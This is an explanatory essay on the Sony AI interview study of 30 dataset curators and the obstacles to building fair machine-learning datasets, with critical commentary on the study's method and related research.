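# "A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets": the Sony AI interview study

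## Earlier work on fair datasets, and how the interviews were done

Developers train and test machine-learning models on datasets, which are collections of examples such as photographs, sentences or medical records. A dataset curator plans, collects, labels, releases or maintains such a collection. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to librarianship and archives, where people have thought about data for centuries.

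Between November 2023 and March 2024, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 curators about the obstacles they had faced in trying to build fair datasets. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) divides these obstacles into those that arise in each phase of building a dataset and those that come from wider pressures on curators, such as common practices in their field, their employers' budgets and the law.

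Three of the eight authors worked at Sony AI, Sony's AI research arm, and three at Arizona State University. Dora Zhao was at Stanford and Georgia Panagiotidou at King's College London. Zhao and colleagues posted a preprint on 10 June 2024 and a revised version on 31 October. On 13 December they presented the work as a talk and a poster at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in its Datasets and Benchmarks track, which began in 2021.

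### How a dataset can make a model unfair

*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) describes how a team filmed people assembling furniture for IKEA Assembly, a dataset for models that recognize human poses and actions. The actors were mostly students from the team's own computer science department, in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women. The team had trouble recruiting more women and lacked the resources to keep trying. When it ran an off-the-shelf pose-estimation program on the recordings, the program did worse on the women than on the men. The team guessed that the datasets used to train the program had too little variety of clothing, including the headscarves that some Iranian participants wore. This is more plausible than the paper's own explanation, which presents the gap as a consequence of the imbalance in the IKEA recordings, because an off-the-shelf program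 had presumably learned from other data.

Training adjusts a model to do well on the examples in its training data, so people who rarely appear there have little effect on the result. Unbalanced test data can then hide the model's poor performance on them. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time on men and 70 percent on women scores 85 percent overall on a test set that is one-quarter women, but 80 percent on an evenly split one. A developer who reads only the overall score will miss the gap in both cases.

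A dataset can also contain spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the data but have nothing to do with the task. If every table in the IKEA recordings had been assembled in the same room, a model could have learned to recognize the room instead of the table. The team reduced this risk by filming different pieces of furniture in each setting.

### What curators could consult by 2023

Documentation templates were the most familiar form of help. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and six co-authors wrote questions for dataset creators to answer in writing, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting data, answer each group at the matching stage of the work, and change course if the questions exposed a problem. *Data Cards* (2022), by Mahima Pushkarna and two co-authors, added a template for a structured summary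 of the essential facts that different users of a dataset need. Zhao and colleagues object that datasheets and similar documents often miss the decisions and trade-offs that curators make before and during collection. That may well be right about how datasheets are used in practice, but it is less fair to their designers, who had asked creators to reflect at those early stages.

In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) at Google went further and proposed a way to organize the whole process of developing a dataset. They argued that datasets are infrastructure, which many people depend on but few notice until it breaks. Software engineers had long dealt with a similar problem by dividing development into stages and writing a document at each one. Hutchinson and colleagues applied this scheme to datasets, with a named owner for each document.

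They took particular care to separate requirements from design. A programmer's requirement might be that a function return a sorted list, while the choice of sorting method belongs to design. In the same way, a team should settle what data it needs, and why, before deciding how to get it. The stages form a loop, since a team may have to return to its requirements after a failed test or a change in the world.

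Zhao and colleagues adopted the five stages as the phases of what they call the dataset lifecycle, with "evaluation" in place of "testing".

| Phase | What curators do | Document that Hutchinson and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Settle the dataset's purpose and the idea of fairness it should meet | Requirements specification |
| Design | Choose the category scheme (the set of labels, for instance for gender or region) and the methods of collection and labeling | Design document |
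| Implementation | Collect, label and package the data | Implementation diary |
| Evaluation | Check the quality of data and labels, and test whether the dataset serves its purpose | Testing report |
| Maintenance | Release the dataset and keep it usable | Maintenance plan |

Hutchinson and colleagues used the scheme to prescribe which records a responsible team should keep. Zhao and colleagues used it to organize what curators told them, placing each difficulty at a stage of the work.

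*Ethical considerations for responsible data curation*, published in 2023 by Jerone Andrews and five co-authors, gave more specific advice. It concerns image datasets that show people, and covers consent, human diversity and the right of data subjects (the people whose images, words or records a dataset contains) to withdraw later. Andrews and two of the co-authors, Zhao and Alice Xiang of Sony AI, went on to work on the interview study, which investigated what happens to such guidance in practice.

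Other researchers had already interviewed practitioners about their work. Orr and Crawford cite a 2021 interview study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, for the finding that dataset work gets less priority and money than model design. Between July and September 2022, Orr and Crawford did their own interviews. They approached 47 creators of datasets that were widely cited or used for large commercial models such as GPT-3, and 18 agreed. The datasets included LAION-5B, a vast collection of images and text from the web, and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Orr and Crawford drew seven recommendations from the interviews, starting with diverse data and thorough audits. *The social construction of datasets*, their companion article, describes four recurring difficulties: the problems of scale, scarce resources, shortcuts in compiling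 and checking data, and ambivalence about who is responsible for a dataset.

One interviewee, who had worked on the WorldStrat dataset, said "there's no real guidelines" for the problems dataset creators share, although *Datasheets for Datasets* was by then four years old. Either this creator had not come across the published advice or it had not seemed usable, and publishing another guideline would not help determine which was true.

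The field had plenty of advice on how to curate a dataset responsibly but little evidence of what happened when curators tried. Zhao and colleagues set out to fill that gap. Earlier studies had found barriers to fairness work inside companies, such as software toolkits that did not fit the products, but had not followed a fair dataset from planning to maintenance. Orr and Crawford had come closest, but they had chosen people for the prominence of their datasets, whether or not fairness had been a goal. Their recommendations came out in May 2024, after the Sony-funded interviews had finished.

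Zhao and colleagues describe their project as a move from theory and guidelines to evidence. *Exploring the Challenges of Fair Dataset Curation* (2024), a blog post Sony AI published shortly before the conference, describes the move in the opposite direction. It also attributes to an interviewee a phrase that Zhao and colleagues wrote, so the paper is the safer source on both the project's aim and its findings.

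### Recruiting and questioning the curators

Participants had to have collected at least one "fair" dataset for machine learning. The team first contacted the creators of public datasets, then advertised on social media and mailing lists, and asked interviewees to suggest others. Of the 204 people contacted, 95 never replied, 51 declined and 28 did not meet the criteria, which left 30. Each participant received a 75-dollar Amazon gift card or its equivalent in local currency. Orr and Crawford, who had not paid their participants, recruited 38 percent of the people they approached, compared with 15 percent here.

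Graduate students were the largest group among the 30 participants, with 13, followed by six postdoctoral researchers and four faculty members. Twenty-three participants worked or studied at universities, four were at companies, two were at academic research institutes and one was at a think tank. Sixteen had built language datasets, nine had built vision datasets, five had built datasets combining the two and three had worked with tabular data, with some people counted more than once. Nineteen participants were in Northern America, eight were in Europe, and there was one each in Southern Asia, Western Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

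The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers worked from a fixed list of questions and added others in response to the answers. They had tested the list in two pilot interviews. Arizona State's ethics board approved the study, and three of the university's researchers, Pooja Chitre, Shawn Walker and Kathleen Pine, did all the recruiting and interviewing. Chitre then transcribed the recordings and removed names, institutions and dataset titles. The rest of the team, including everyone at Sony AI, saw only the redacted transcripts.

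The interviewers first asked participants about their jobs and the data they collected. They then asked how each participant's organization defined fairness, how it had decided on that definition, and how making a dataset fair worked in practice. Next they asked about difficulties and any workarounds. In the most distinctive question, which is hard to answer with a statement of principle, they asked for a story about a time when the participant "had to sacrifice something to increase the fairness of the dataset" or had given up fairness to gain something else. Toward the end, they asked what general guidelines should contain.

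The interview script has several questions about challenges, which makes reports of problems more likely, although it includes a follow-up for people who could recall none, about why things had gone smoothly. The interviews can therefore show which obstacles people described and how they arose, but the mere existence of obstacles is not a discovery. The questions also refer to "your organization," which suits company employees better than doctoral students, and most of the participants were in universities.

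### From transcripts to themes

Zhao and colleagues used thematic analysis, in which researchers tag passages of a transcript with short labels, called codes, and then group the codes into broader themes. They began with codes taken from the existing literature on fair data collection. Four of them coded the same interview independently, then met to discuss every difference. They did the same with a second interview, settled on a final codebook, and divided the remaining 28 interviews equally among themselves. The contributions statement lists Zhao, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Andrews and Pine as the coders.

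The team turned codes into themes in a separate step. Each member wrote down the themes they had noticed, with supporting quotations, and the group condensed these into the headings of the taxonomy over four joint sessions.

The authors call their approach abductive, meaning that they moved between what earlier work had led them to expect and what the interviews contained. This is a more modest description than "inductive", which would imply that the categories came from the transcripts alone. Because earlier work shaped both the interview questions and the analysis, the taxonomy's frequent agreement with earlier papers is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had reached the same conclusions independently. The concrete cases don't have this weakness, because no codebook could have supplied them.

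The paper reports no measure of agreement between the coders, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people's labels match beyond what chance would produce. The four coders reached agreement through discussion. There is a case for this, since a high score shows that people can apply a set of labels consistently but doesn't show that the labels are good. Several of the curators raised a similar objection to agreement scores in their own projects. Still, 28 of the 30 interviews apparently had a single coder, so readers can't tell how much the results would have changed if another coder had worked on the same transcripts.

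### Why the team left fairness undefined

The researchers asked participants for their own definitions of fairness, rather than supplying one, to accommodate different perspectives. Nearly all participants said that what counts as fair depends on the field, the task and the culture. A definition fixed in advance, such as equal numbers of images for each demographic group, would have excluded much of what they described.

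From the participants' own definitions the authors drew three dimensions of fairness:

- **Composition** concerns what the data contain, and above all whether they represent a diverse range of people and circumstances.
- **Process** concerns the treatment of the people involved, including fair pay for data subjects and data workers (the people paid to collect or label data) and recognition for curators.
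- **Release** concerns whether the finished dataset is transparent and open to others.

On this view, a set of portraits with balanced demographics can still be unfair if the annotators who labeled it were paid too little. Most technical writing on the subject deals only with composition, so this broader definition of fairness is one of the study's contributions. But it also makes participants' answers harder to compare. Two participants who both say that fairness took extra time may have been thinking of different things, such as more varied images or better wages. And once fairness includes credit for curators and open access for users, almost any difficulty in data work, even a dead link, can count as a fairness problem. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many participants had each dimension in mind.

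### How much weight the interviews can bear

The authors acknowledge the sample's two most obvious weaknesses. Only three participants came from outside North America and Europe, even though the neglect of other regions is a recurring complaint in the study. Most participants worked in academia, so the study may have missed problems specific to companies.

Self-selection may also have skewed the sample. People who answer an email about fair datasets and spend an hour discussing them probably care more about the subject than those who ignore it, and personal referrals tend to lead to people with similar views. Participants also had to have collected a dataset, which might have excluded curators who ran out of money halfway or whose lawyers stopped the project, the cases where the obstacles were worst.

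Redaction kept the participants anonymous, which must have made it easier for them to speak frankly about employers and vendors. Orr and Crawford let their interviewees choose to be identified by name or by dataset, so readers can often compare an account with the dataset it describes. Readers can't do this with the Sony-funded interviews, so those interviews are evidence only of what curators say happened.

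Sony Research paid for the study, and Andrews and Xiang, both at Sony AI, secured the funding. Andrews conceived the project with Zhao, and two of the four coders were Sony AI employees. Leaving the interviews to Arizona State protected the participants' identities, but Sony employees still helped interpret what the participants said. There is no obvious sign that this softened the results, and the taxonomy includes an entry for companies that promote fairness for marketing but do little about it.

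The paper also doesn't count how many people raised each challenge. It sometimes lists participants by number, but the lists are incomplete. For example, it lists four people beside the tension between fairness and usefulness, then quotes others on the same tension in the next paragraph. The study can't support claims that one challenge is more common than another, or that a given share of curators face it.

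Interviews like these are meant to show the range of things that can go wrong and how they happen, and 30 is a respectable number for that. If the participants had been a random draw, a problem that one curator in ten would mention would have had a 96 percent chance of coming up at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). The authors also report reaching thematic saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. But both reassurances apply only to the kinds of people in the sample. Only four participants came from industry, and a problem that one industry curator in ten would mention would have had a 34 percent chance of coming up among them (1 − 0.9⁴). The authors call their taxonomy "comprehensive", which is too strong a word for its coverage of companies.

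## The obstacles met while building a dataset

The half of the taxonomy that follows the dataset lifecycle contains 16 challenges. Zhao and colleagues illustrate them with remarks from participants, identified only as P1 to P30. Some entries draw on several detailed accounts, but the entry on fair pay for data workers is a single sentence citing seven participants who were worried about it.

| Phase | Challenge | What gets in the way | What the curator may give up |
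|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Scoping the dataset | Nobody can check billions of items | Size or oversight |
| Requirements | Choosing a definition of fairness | Many definitions, limited budget | Diversity in some respects |
| Design | Creating a fair category scheme | Every category groups unlike people | Detail |
| Design | Fitting the scheme to available data | Missing records and languages | Whole groups or languages |
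| Implementation | Finding diverse data | The web favors some places and people | Coverage of ordinary life |
| Implementation | Finding data collectors | Few contacts, poor internet, few phones | Small or remote regions |
| Implementation | Finding diverse, expert annotators | Scarce experts, limits on personal questions | Local knowledge |
| Implementation | Vendor transparency | Confidential pay, poor communication | Knowledge of working conditions |
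| Implementation | Language barriers | Curators cannot check translations | Control over meaning |
| Implementation | Fair data labor | Platforms leave pay to researchers | Decent pay or more data |
| Evaluation | Gold-standard methods | Votes, agreement scores and filters favor uniformity | Minority views and dialects |
| Evaluation | Lack of benchmark datasets | No fair dataset for comparison | Proof of improvement |
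| Evaluation | Immeasurable constructs | Some kinds of fairness resist numbers | Certainty about success |
| Evaluation | Spurious correlations | Too many to find | Control over what models learn |
| Maintenance | Unstable infrastructure | Links and platforms disappear | Balance |
| Maintenance | Tracing use | Citations are a poor record | Knowledge of misuse |

### Deciding on size and on a kind of fairness

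P13 doubted that people would train models on fair datasets unless the datasets were very large. But size makes oversight harder. With a billion face images, P18 said, nobody could find each person and ask for their agreement. Looking at each image for just one second would take one person almost 32 years without a break. P26 would have preferred small datasets for small models with specific uses. P12 and P13 turned to evaluation datasets, which can be much smaller than training datasets. That kept the work manageable, but they gave up direct influence on what models learn.

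Curators also have to decide what fairness means for their dataset. P19 said the literature contained more than two dozen definitions of fairness. P2 noted that much of this work deals with race, which takes a different form in South Asia than in America, so a borrowed definition can miss the divisions that matter locally.

P18 said that complete diversity in race, geography, time of day and everything else was impossible: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." P18 called this the "no free lunch theorem", borrowing the name of a result about learning algorithms, but arithmetic explains it better. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 photographs and wants to divide them evenly among ten regions, six skin tones and four times of day. Each of the 240 combinations gets about 42 photographs. Adding five age groups cuts that to about eight. A bigger budget would ease this problem, but it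 would not reconcile contradictory definitions. For example, a dataset can't contain equal numbers from every group and also mirror a population in which the groups differ in size.

### Category schemes that are too coarse

P2 thought the ideal category scheme would be as detailed as possible, but lack of time and data forced curators to use broader categories. P18 used "Asia" as a category despite knowing how varied the region is. A good score on "Asia" as a whole can then hide poor results in Laos.

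Curators sometimes inherit their categories. P1 and P5 objected to the two-value gender field that is common in medical data. The healthcare system had not recorded any other genders, so P1 could only mention the limitation in the resulting paper, and later users can't recover the missing information. Analysts can add to the problem by deleting categories with few members. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites a finding that 42 percent of experiments excluded minorities in this way.

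Zhao and colleagues list the creation of a fair scheme and the availability of data for it as separate challenges, but they illustrate both with P1's gender field. The two are hard to separate because every extra category needs its own data. P3 wanted to include more languages but had training data only for Spanish and Arabic. P25 spent two years downloading material by hand because the source didn't allow automated collection.

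### Finding data beyond the usual places

P18 found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in the captions of large image datasets. English captions over-represented the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries, while Japan ranked first in Japanese captions. Curators who search only in English therefore narrow the range of countries before they choose any images.

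A dataset with a good spread of countries can still give a false picture of everyday life. P12 pointed out that people don't put photographs of stoves online to train models. Many of the pictures come from shops, so the stoves look clean and new. P4 thought that data from e-commerce and social media companies would help, but outsiders could not get it.

The alternative is to pay people to take new photographs. P12 had trouble finding collectors in very small regions, where the work also cost more. Some collectors would have needed smartphones, and the project would have needed more local staff. Munir and colleagues report that most annotation tasks are unusable for people who have only a smartphone, about 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies.

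### Whether synthetic data can fill the gaps

Participants were skeptical that generating the missing examples would get around these problems. P19 granted that synthetic data might fill in some missing points, but said "it's still the same underlying data distribution, right?"

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, largely agree with P19 about one common method, training a generator on the incomplete dataset itself. Such a generator can produce variations on what it has learned, but it can't add information about people missing from that dataset. The paper also describes a different result when generators draw on outside sources. Ktena and colleagues trained image generators on external medical collections, including unlabeled images from the setting where the diagnostic model would operate. Adding synthetic examples of under-represented groups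 made the model's accuracy more even across groups. P19's objection is therefore too broad if it covers all synthetic data.

Repeated training on synthetic text can also make an existing bias worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model complete the openings of real biographies and trained it on the results, repeating this cycle five times. They tested how well it recognized the professions of men and women from other biographies. Their measure of the gap between the sexes rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Over the same period, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55.

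Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual measures reveal any damage, but this is only partly convincing. They calculated perplexity on each round's training text, which may be easy for the model to predict because the model wrote it. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42 to 32 percent, which a developer would notice. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.82 in the second round but was back to 13.45 by the fifth, as the model got worse at recognizing professions. The experiment supports the participants' worry, but it doesn't show that bias grows with every round.

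### Annotators, vendors and pay

P22 said a local expert could label a region's building styles much better than an outsider. But experts are hard to hire. P1 offered $75 to $100 an hour for medical experts to annotate radiology data and still had trouble finding them.

Recruiting diverse annotators can also conflict with the law. P2 wanted a range of backgrounds and beliefs, but in some countries it may be illegal to ask about them. A curator who can't ask has no direct way to show that the annotators are diverse or to check whether different groups label differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists invasion of privacy and misrepresentation of people's identities among the risks of asking, but also warns that pooling everyone's answers can average away minority views.

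Data vendors can supply workers in places a curator can't easily reach, but using them often reduces transparency. P12 believed that pay was "calibrated across different countries" but never saw the exact figures, which were confidential. Fairness in composition conflicts with fairness in process here, because the vendor that makes the data more diverse also prevents the curator from checking how it treats the workers. P6 found that one vendor's platform made it hard to talk to workers. Zhao and colleagues also report that vendors may conceal workers' identities, but the interview evidence for this is weaker because they refer to P2, whose quoted remark is about the law, not vendors.

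P6 complained that many platforms leave fair pay up to individual researchers, which "sets absolutely the wrong incentives." On a fixed budget, doubling the hourly rate roughly halves how much labeling a project can buy. Low or insecure pay may also affect the labels. Munir and colleagues describe workers in the Global South who fear they will not be paid, so they guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view. A curator who recruits annotators from many cultures could therefore still get uniform answers.

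Translation similarly makes curators depend on other people's judgment. P3's team relied on translators for decisions about Spanish that some of its members could not make themselves. The English phrase "the doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, for example, but a Spanish translator usually has to choose between *el doctor* and *la doctora*. That choice could change the result in a dataset meant to test gender bias. A mistranslated consent form could mean that data subjects never agreed to what the curator thinks they did.

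### How a majority vote can erase a group's view

Several annotators often label the same item, and the curator keeps the label most of them chose. This works well when there is a right answer and the mistakes are scattered. P24 objected that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions.

In the invented example below, ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, decide whether five comments are offensive.

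| Comment | "Offensive" votes in A (of 7) | "Offensive" votes in B (of 3) | Total (of 10) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 7 | 3 | 10 | Offensive |
| Remark about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not offensive |
| Stereotype about B | 1 | 3 | 4 | Not offensive |
| Backhanded compliment to B | 0 | 3 | 3 | Not offensive |
| Slang that B uses among friends | 6 | 0 | 6 | Offensive |

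The members of B agree with one another on every comment, but the majority label contradicts them on the last three. The finished dataset contains no sign of this disagreement. A model that reproduces all five labels will score 100 percent, although B's members would consider it right only 40 percent of the time.

Agreement scores can make the problem worse. Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of annotators agree beyond chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible difference. In the example, pairs of annotators agree 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected by chance, so kappa is (0.693 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or about 0.38. If the curator drops the three members of B, kappa doubles to 0.76. The dataset now looks more reliable because it has lost one of the two points of view. A curator who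 recruits diverse annotators may therefore get a lower score, which reviewers may take as a sign of poor data.

Disagreement of this kind is common in real datasets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labeled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labelers disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels was right on about 80 percent of the unanimous posts in the test set but only 58 percent of the disputed ones. This drop is hard to interpret because the researchers apparently counted the majority label as correct even on disputed posts.

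Annotators also highlighted the words that were reasons for their labels. On posts where they disagreed over whether the speech was hateful or merely offensive, 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels had more than half of their highlighted words in common. Many had evidently noticed the same words and judged them differently. But HateXplain does not record the annotators' backgrounds, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether annotators from different groups were more likely to disagree.

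DICES, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, does record them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used it to derive readable rules from the judgments of different demographic groups. For most groups, they found conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had labeled safe. They also found that some annotators had mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, when their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Majority voting helps remove errors like these, and a curator who keeps every dissenting label will keep them too.

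### Filters that remove dialect

Automated cleaning can also make a dataset more uniform. P14 said that quality filters removed African American and Hispanic vernacular because it was not "perfect English". *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) explains one way this happens. A program scores how likely each text is to be in English, and the curator discards texts that score below a chosen threshold, which can exclude non-standard English.

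In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Their document counts for C4, a large collection of web text, show that a filter based on a list of forbidden words removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language.

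However, the classifier was unreliable. Annotators who spoke African American Language found its features in fewer than half of the texts they checked. Deas and colleagues also judged that more than a quarter of the C4 texts in this variety might be unsuitable for models to imitate and might reinforce stereotypes. Removing the filter would bring back both everyday speech and caricatures of it.

### Proving that a dataset is fairer

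Curators usually show a dataset's value by comparing it with existing ones. P12, who had built a geographically diverse dataset, had nothing suitable to compare it with: "Since we don't have a dataset that is fair..., you are arguing in circles." P21 added that researchers feel pressure to use well-known benchmarks even when they don't suit the purpose.

Kulynych and colleagues describe the same circular problem with synthetic data. Developers use it because they lack real data about some group, but without real data they can't test whether the synthetic data has helped. Kulynych and colleagues also suggest a partial solution, since a few hundred representative examples may be enough for testing when training would need thousands. This makes P12 and P13's decision to build small evaluation datasets look less like a compromise. But testing again requires someone to choose a definition, this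 time of "representative".

P14 doubted that fairness could be measured at all, and P28 thought any measure would probably miss something. This objection is stronger for some kinds of fairness than for others. Counting images cannot establish whether a portrayal is respectful, but hourly pay is easy to measure, and P12's difficulty was that the vendor kept the figures secret.

Spurious correlations can be measured, but there are too many to eliminate. A dataset with 100 recorded attributes has 4,950 pairs to check, and many misleading patterns involve things that nobody recorded. Munir and colleagues mention medical images in which hospital logos served as clues to the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing every correlation with demographic attributes is virtually impossible. They cite *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), by Nicole Meister, Zhao and others, as evidence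 that such correlations are everywhere.

### Keeping a dataset balanced after release

Many datasets contain links to images or posts instead of copies, and the links stop working. During the experiments in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), the links were dead for about 10 percent of the images in LAION-5B. The losses grow over time. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites Pew research in which about 38 percent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later.

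Losses do the most harm to fairness when they affect one group more than another. If a dataset links to 500 images from each of two groups and loses 5 percent of one and 30 percent of the other, 475 images remain from the first group and 350 from the second. Uneven losses are likely on social media, where content often disappears for a reason. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) gives the example of Chinese censors, who remove posts within 24 hours if they promote collective action.

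Curators who share images as links have to keep checking the links and replacing images that disappear. *VisoGender* (2023), a gender-bias test built on links, promised checks every six months. One interviewee, P8, wanted replacements to be as diverse as the originals, which is harder than finding similar pictures. *Public Domain 12M* matches replacements on features such as visual similarity, image size and aesthetic score, none of which guarantees that the new picture shows someone from the same group.

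Storing the images themselves prevents dead links from affecting a dataset's contents. *MONET* (2026) does this for its 103.8 million captioned images. But some participants had chosen links to avoid violating copyright. Links also give data subjects some control that stored copies don't, because a person who deletes a photograph from the web removes it from future downloads.

Once a dataset is public, its curator may not know who is using it. Many curators count citations, but P2 found it hard to tell whether a paper had used the data or only mentioned the idea. Companies that train models without publishing leave no citations. Participants valued openness as part of releasing a dataset fairly, but it makes misuse harder to detect. P6 did not discover that some people were using a dataset in unintended ways until they wrote to ask about confusing results.

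## The pressures around the curators

Some of the obstacles that curators described span several phases of the work. A shortage of money, for example, limits how many people a team can pay to collect data and, years later, can leave the dataset's dead links unrepaired. The second half of the taxonomy contains 13 such challenges, which Zhao and colleagues sorted into five levels, from the individual contributor to society.

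| Level | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Individual | Contributors' positionality |
| Discipline | Little recognition for dataset work; incentives that favor models; low awareness of guidance; responsibility left to those who already care |
| Organization | Lack of resources; ethics washing |
| Regulation | Laws that differ by place; legal risk; limited knowledge of the law |
| Society and politics | Disputed and changing ideas of fairness; the gap between social reality and models; unequal power |

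A summary table in the paper's appendix lists only 11 of them, leaving out incentives and legal risk. Incentives overlap heavily with recognition, but omitting legal risk is a greater loss, because Zhao and colleagues tell their most concrete stories about the law under that heading.

### Why the levels are nested

The arrangement comes from the social ecological model, which pictures the influences on a person as nested levels. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used it in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development* (1977) to describe how people develop. The levels closest to the person are settings such as home, school and work, and the connections among them. Institutions such as the mass media are farther out, and affect people who are not part of them. The outermost level consists of patterns shared across a culture, including its laws and unspoken beliefs. Bronfenbrenner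 compared these patterns to blueprints because they make one school classroom in a society look and work much like another.

Nesting the levels implies that a cause at an outer level can act through the inner ones. A flat list could include both copyright and dead links without showing that one leads to the other. Zhao and colleagues only briefly explain why they nested the levels, which they also describe as interconnected. They want to draw attention to changes at the outermost level, which they expect to affect many curators at once.

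The socio-ecological model is an imperfect fit. The study's diagram places the discipline inside the organization, but machine learning extends across thousands of universities and companies. In the original model, people also affect their surroundings, as the University of Minnesota's *About the Socio-Ecological Model* notes, whereas the interviews mostly describe outside pressure on curators. The levels are probably most useful as a guide to who could change something, such as a conference, an employer or a legislature.

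The interviews also can't establish which level constrains curators most, since curators may misjudge what is holding them back. P11 connected the lack of time and money to the incentives in machine learning, while P1 blamed organizations that won't pay for upkeep, so a similar shortage appears at two levels. Bronfenbrenner wanted researchers to test the influence of surroundings by comparing them systematically, through random assignment or natural experiments. Here, that might mean comparing similar datasets built with and without a maintenance grant. Without such comparisons, the idea that changes at the outer levels would help most is a reasonable guess.

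### What curators bring and what their field rewards

Positionality is how a person's background and standing shape what they notice and decide. P24 said it had influenced the choice of research questions and even what counted as a good dataset. It is hard to notice in oneself: "There's this stuff we swim in that we don't really realize is even there."

Participants found it difficult to tell how much their perspectives had changed a dataset. Researchers can study annotators' influence by comparing the labels that different groups give to the same item, but hardly anyone builds the same dataset twice with different curators. P27 recommended that curators ask whether a project fits their values and identity. That could expose a conflict they are aware of, but it wouldn't reveal the unnoticed assumptions that worried P24.

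The four discipline-level challenges reinforce one another. P21 called data "a second-class citizen in ML research", and P11 said the field placed little value on datasets as contributions. Ethical collection of diverse data is slow and expensive, so a researcher who takes more care publishes later and gets little extra credit. P25 saw other researchers use whatever data would let them publish.

This leaves the work to people with, in P24's words, "a strong sense of justice and fairness". P25 had never heard teammates say that a dataset had to be fair. But every participant had built a dataset meant to be fair, so what the study reports about less interested researchers comes from their colleagues. Those researchers might have given other reasons, such as doubts about whether the extra work improves a model.

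P29 could not remember any explicit guidelines for collecting fair datasets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because much of the guidance appears outside the main machine-learning conferences. The creator of WorldStrat had made a similar complaint to Orr and Crawford. Inexperience may be another reason. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) surveyed industry practitioners and found that limited awareness among people early in their careers was a major barrier. Many of the curators in the Sony-funded study were graduate students.

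### Money and ethics washing

P1 said, "If you have money, you can have a very high quality of data." P24 found it hard to persuade anyone to spend thousands on a dataset of recordings. P29 wanted to pay data workers and data subjects more than the minimum wages common in academia.

Upkeep is especially hard to fund because it continues after the publication that justified the original grant. P1 said no university or company wanted to keep paying for it every year. How a dataset is stored also affects who pays. *Public Domain 12M* points out that when a dataset contains only links, every download uses the bandwidth of the original websites, many of which belong to public institutions. A curator who stores the images pays for that bandwidth instead.

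Participants also complained of ethics washing, or promoting fairness in public without acting on it. P16, an academic, described the language of fairness as "external lip service" that gave way to economic goals. P22, who worked in industry, said many big companies did "responsible AI shenanigans" for marketing and then moved on to the next new thing. Only four participants worked in industry, and P22 is the only one quoted on this subject, so the quotes show that the suspicion exists both inside and outside companies, but not how common ethics washing is.

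P22 described arguing with clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1 percent of their customers. A high overall score can hide complete failure for so small a group, so a client can neglect it without intending to deceive.

The survey by Malik and colleagues supports the broader claim that companies do less than they say they should. Most respondents considered diversity and inclusion essential for reducing bias, but practice was inconsistent. The paper also cites a 2024 survey by the software company Workday in which four in five employees said their employer had not yet shared guidelines on responsible AI use. Neither result shows that the public statements were insincere, since a company may mean what it says and still lack the money or skill to do it.

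### Laws that curators fear and may not know

P2 pointed out that American or European laws may not suit a South Asian country with very different social conditions. A curator who wants data from many places may therefore have to work under several sets of rules. P8 described "a big learning curve" in finding out what the team could store, and consulted an intellectual property lawyer, which not every project can afford to do.

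P5 worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prevented its release. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an example of legal risk. It was a setback for P5, but the same law may have protected the patients. Fairness in release, which favors openness, conflicted here with fairness toward the patients.

Large scraped datasets carry a different risk, because their curators can't inspect everything in them. P21 mentioned the discovery of links to child sexual abuse images in a widely used dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, in which the developers of LAION-5B withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after a researcher found such links, and released a version without the detected links in August 2024.

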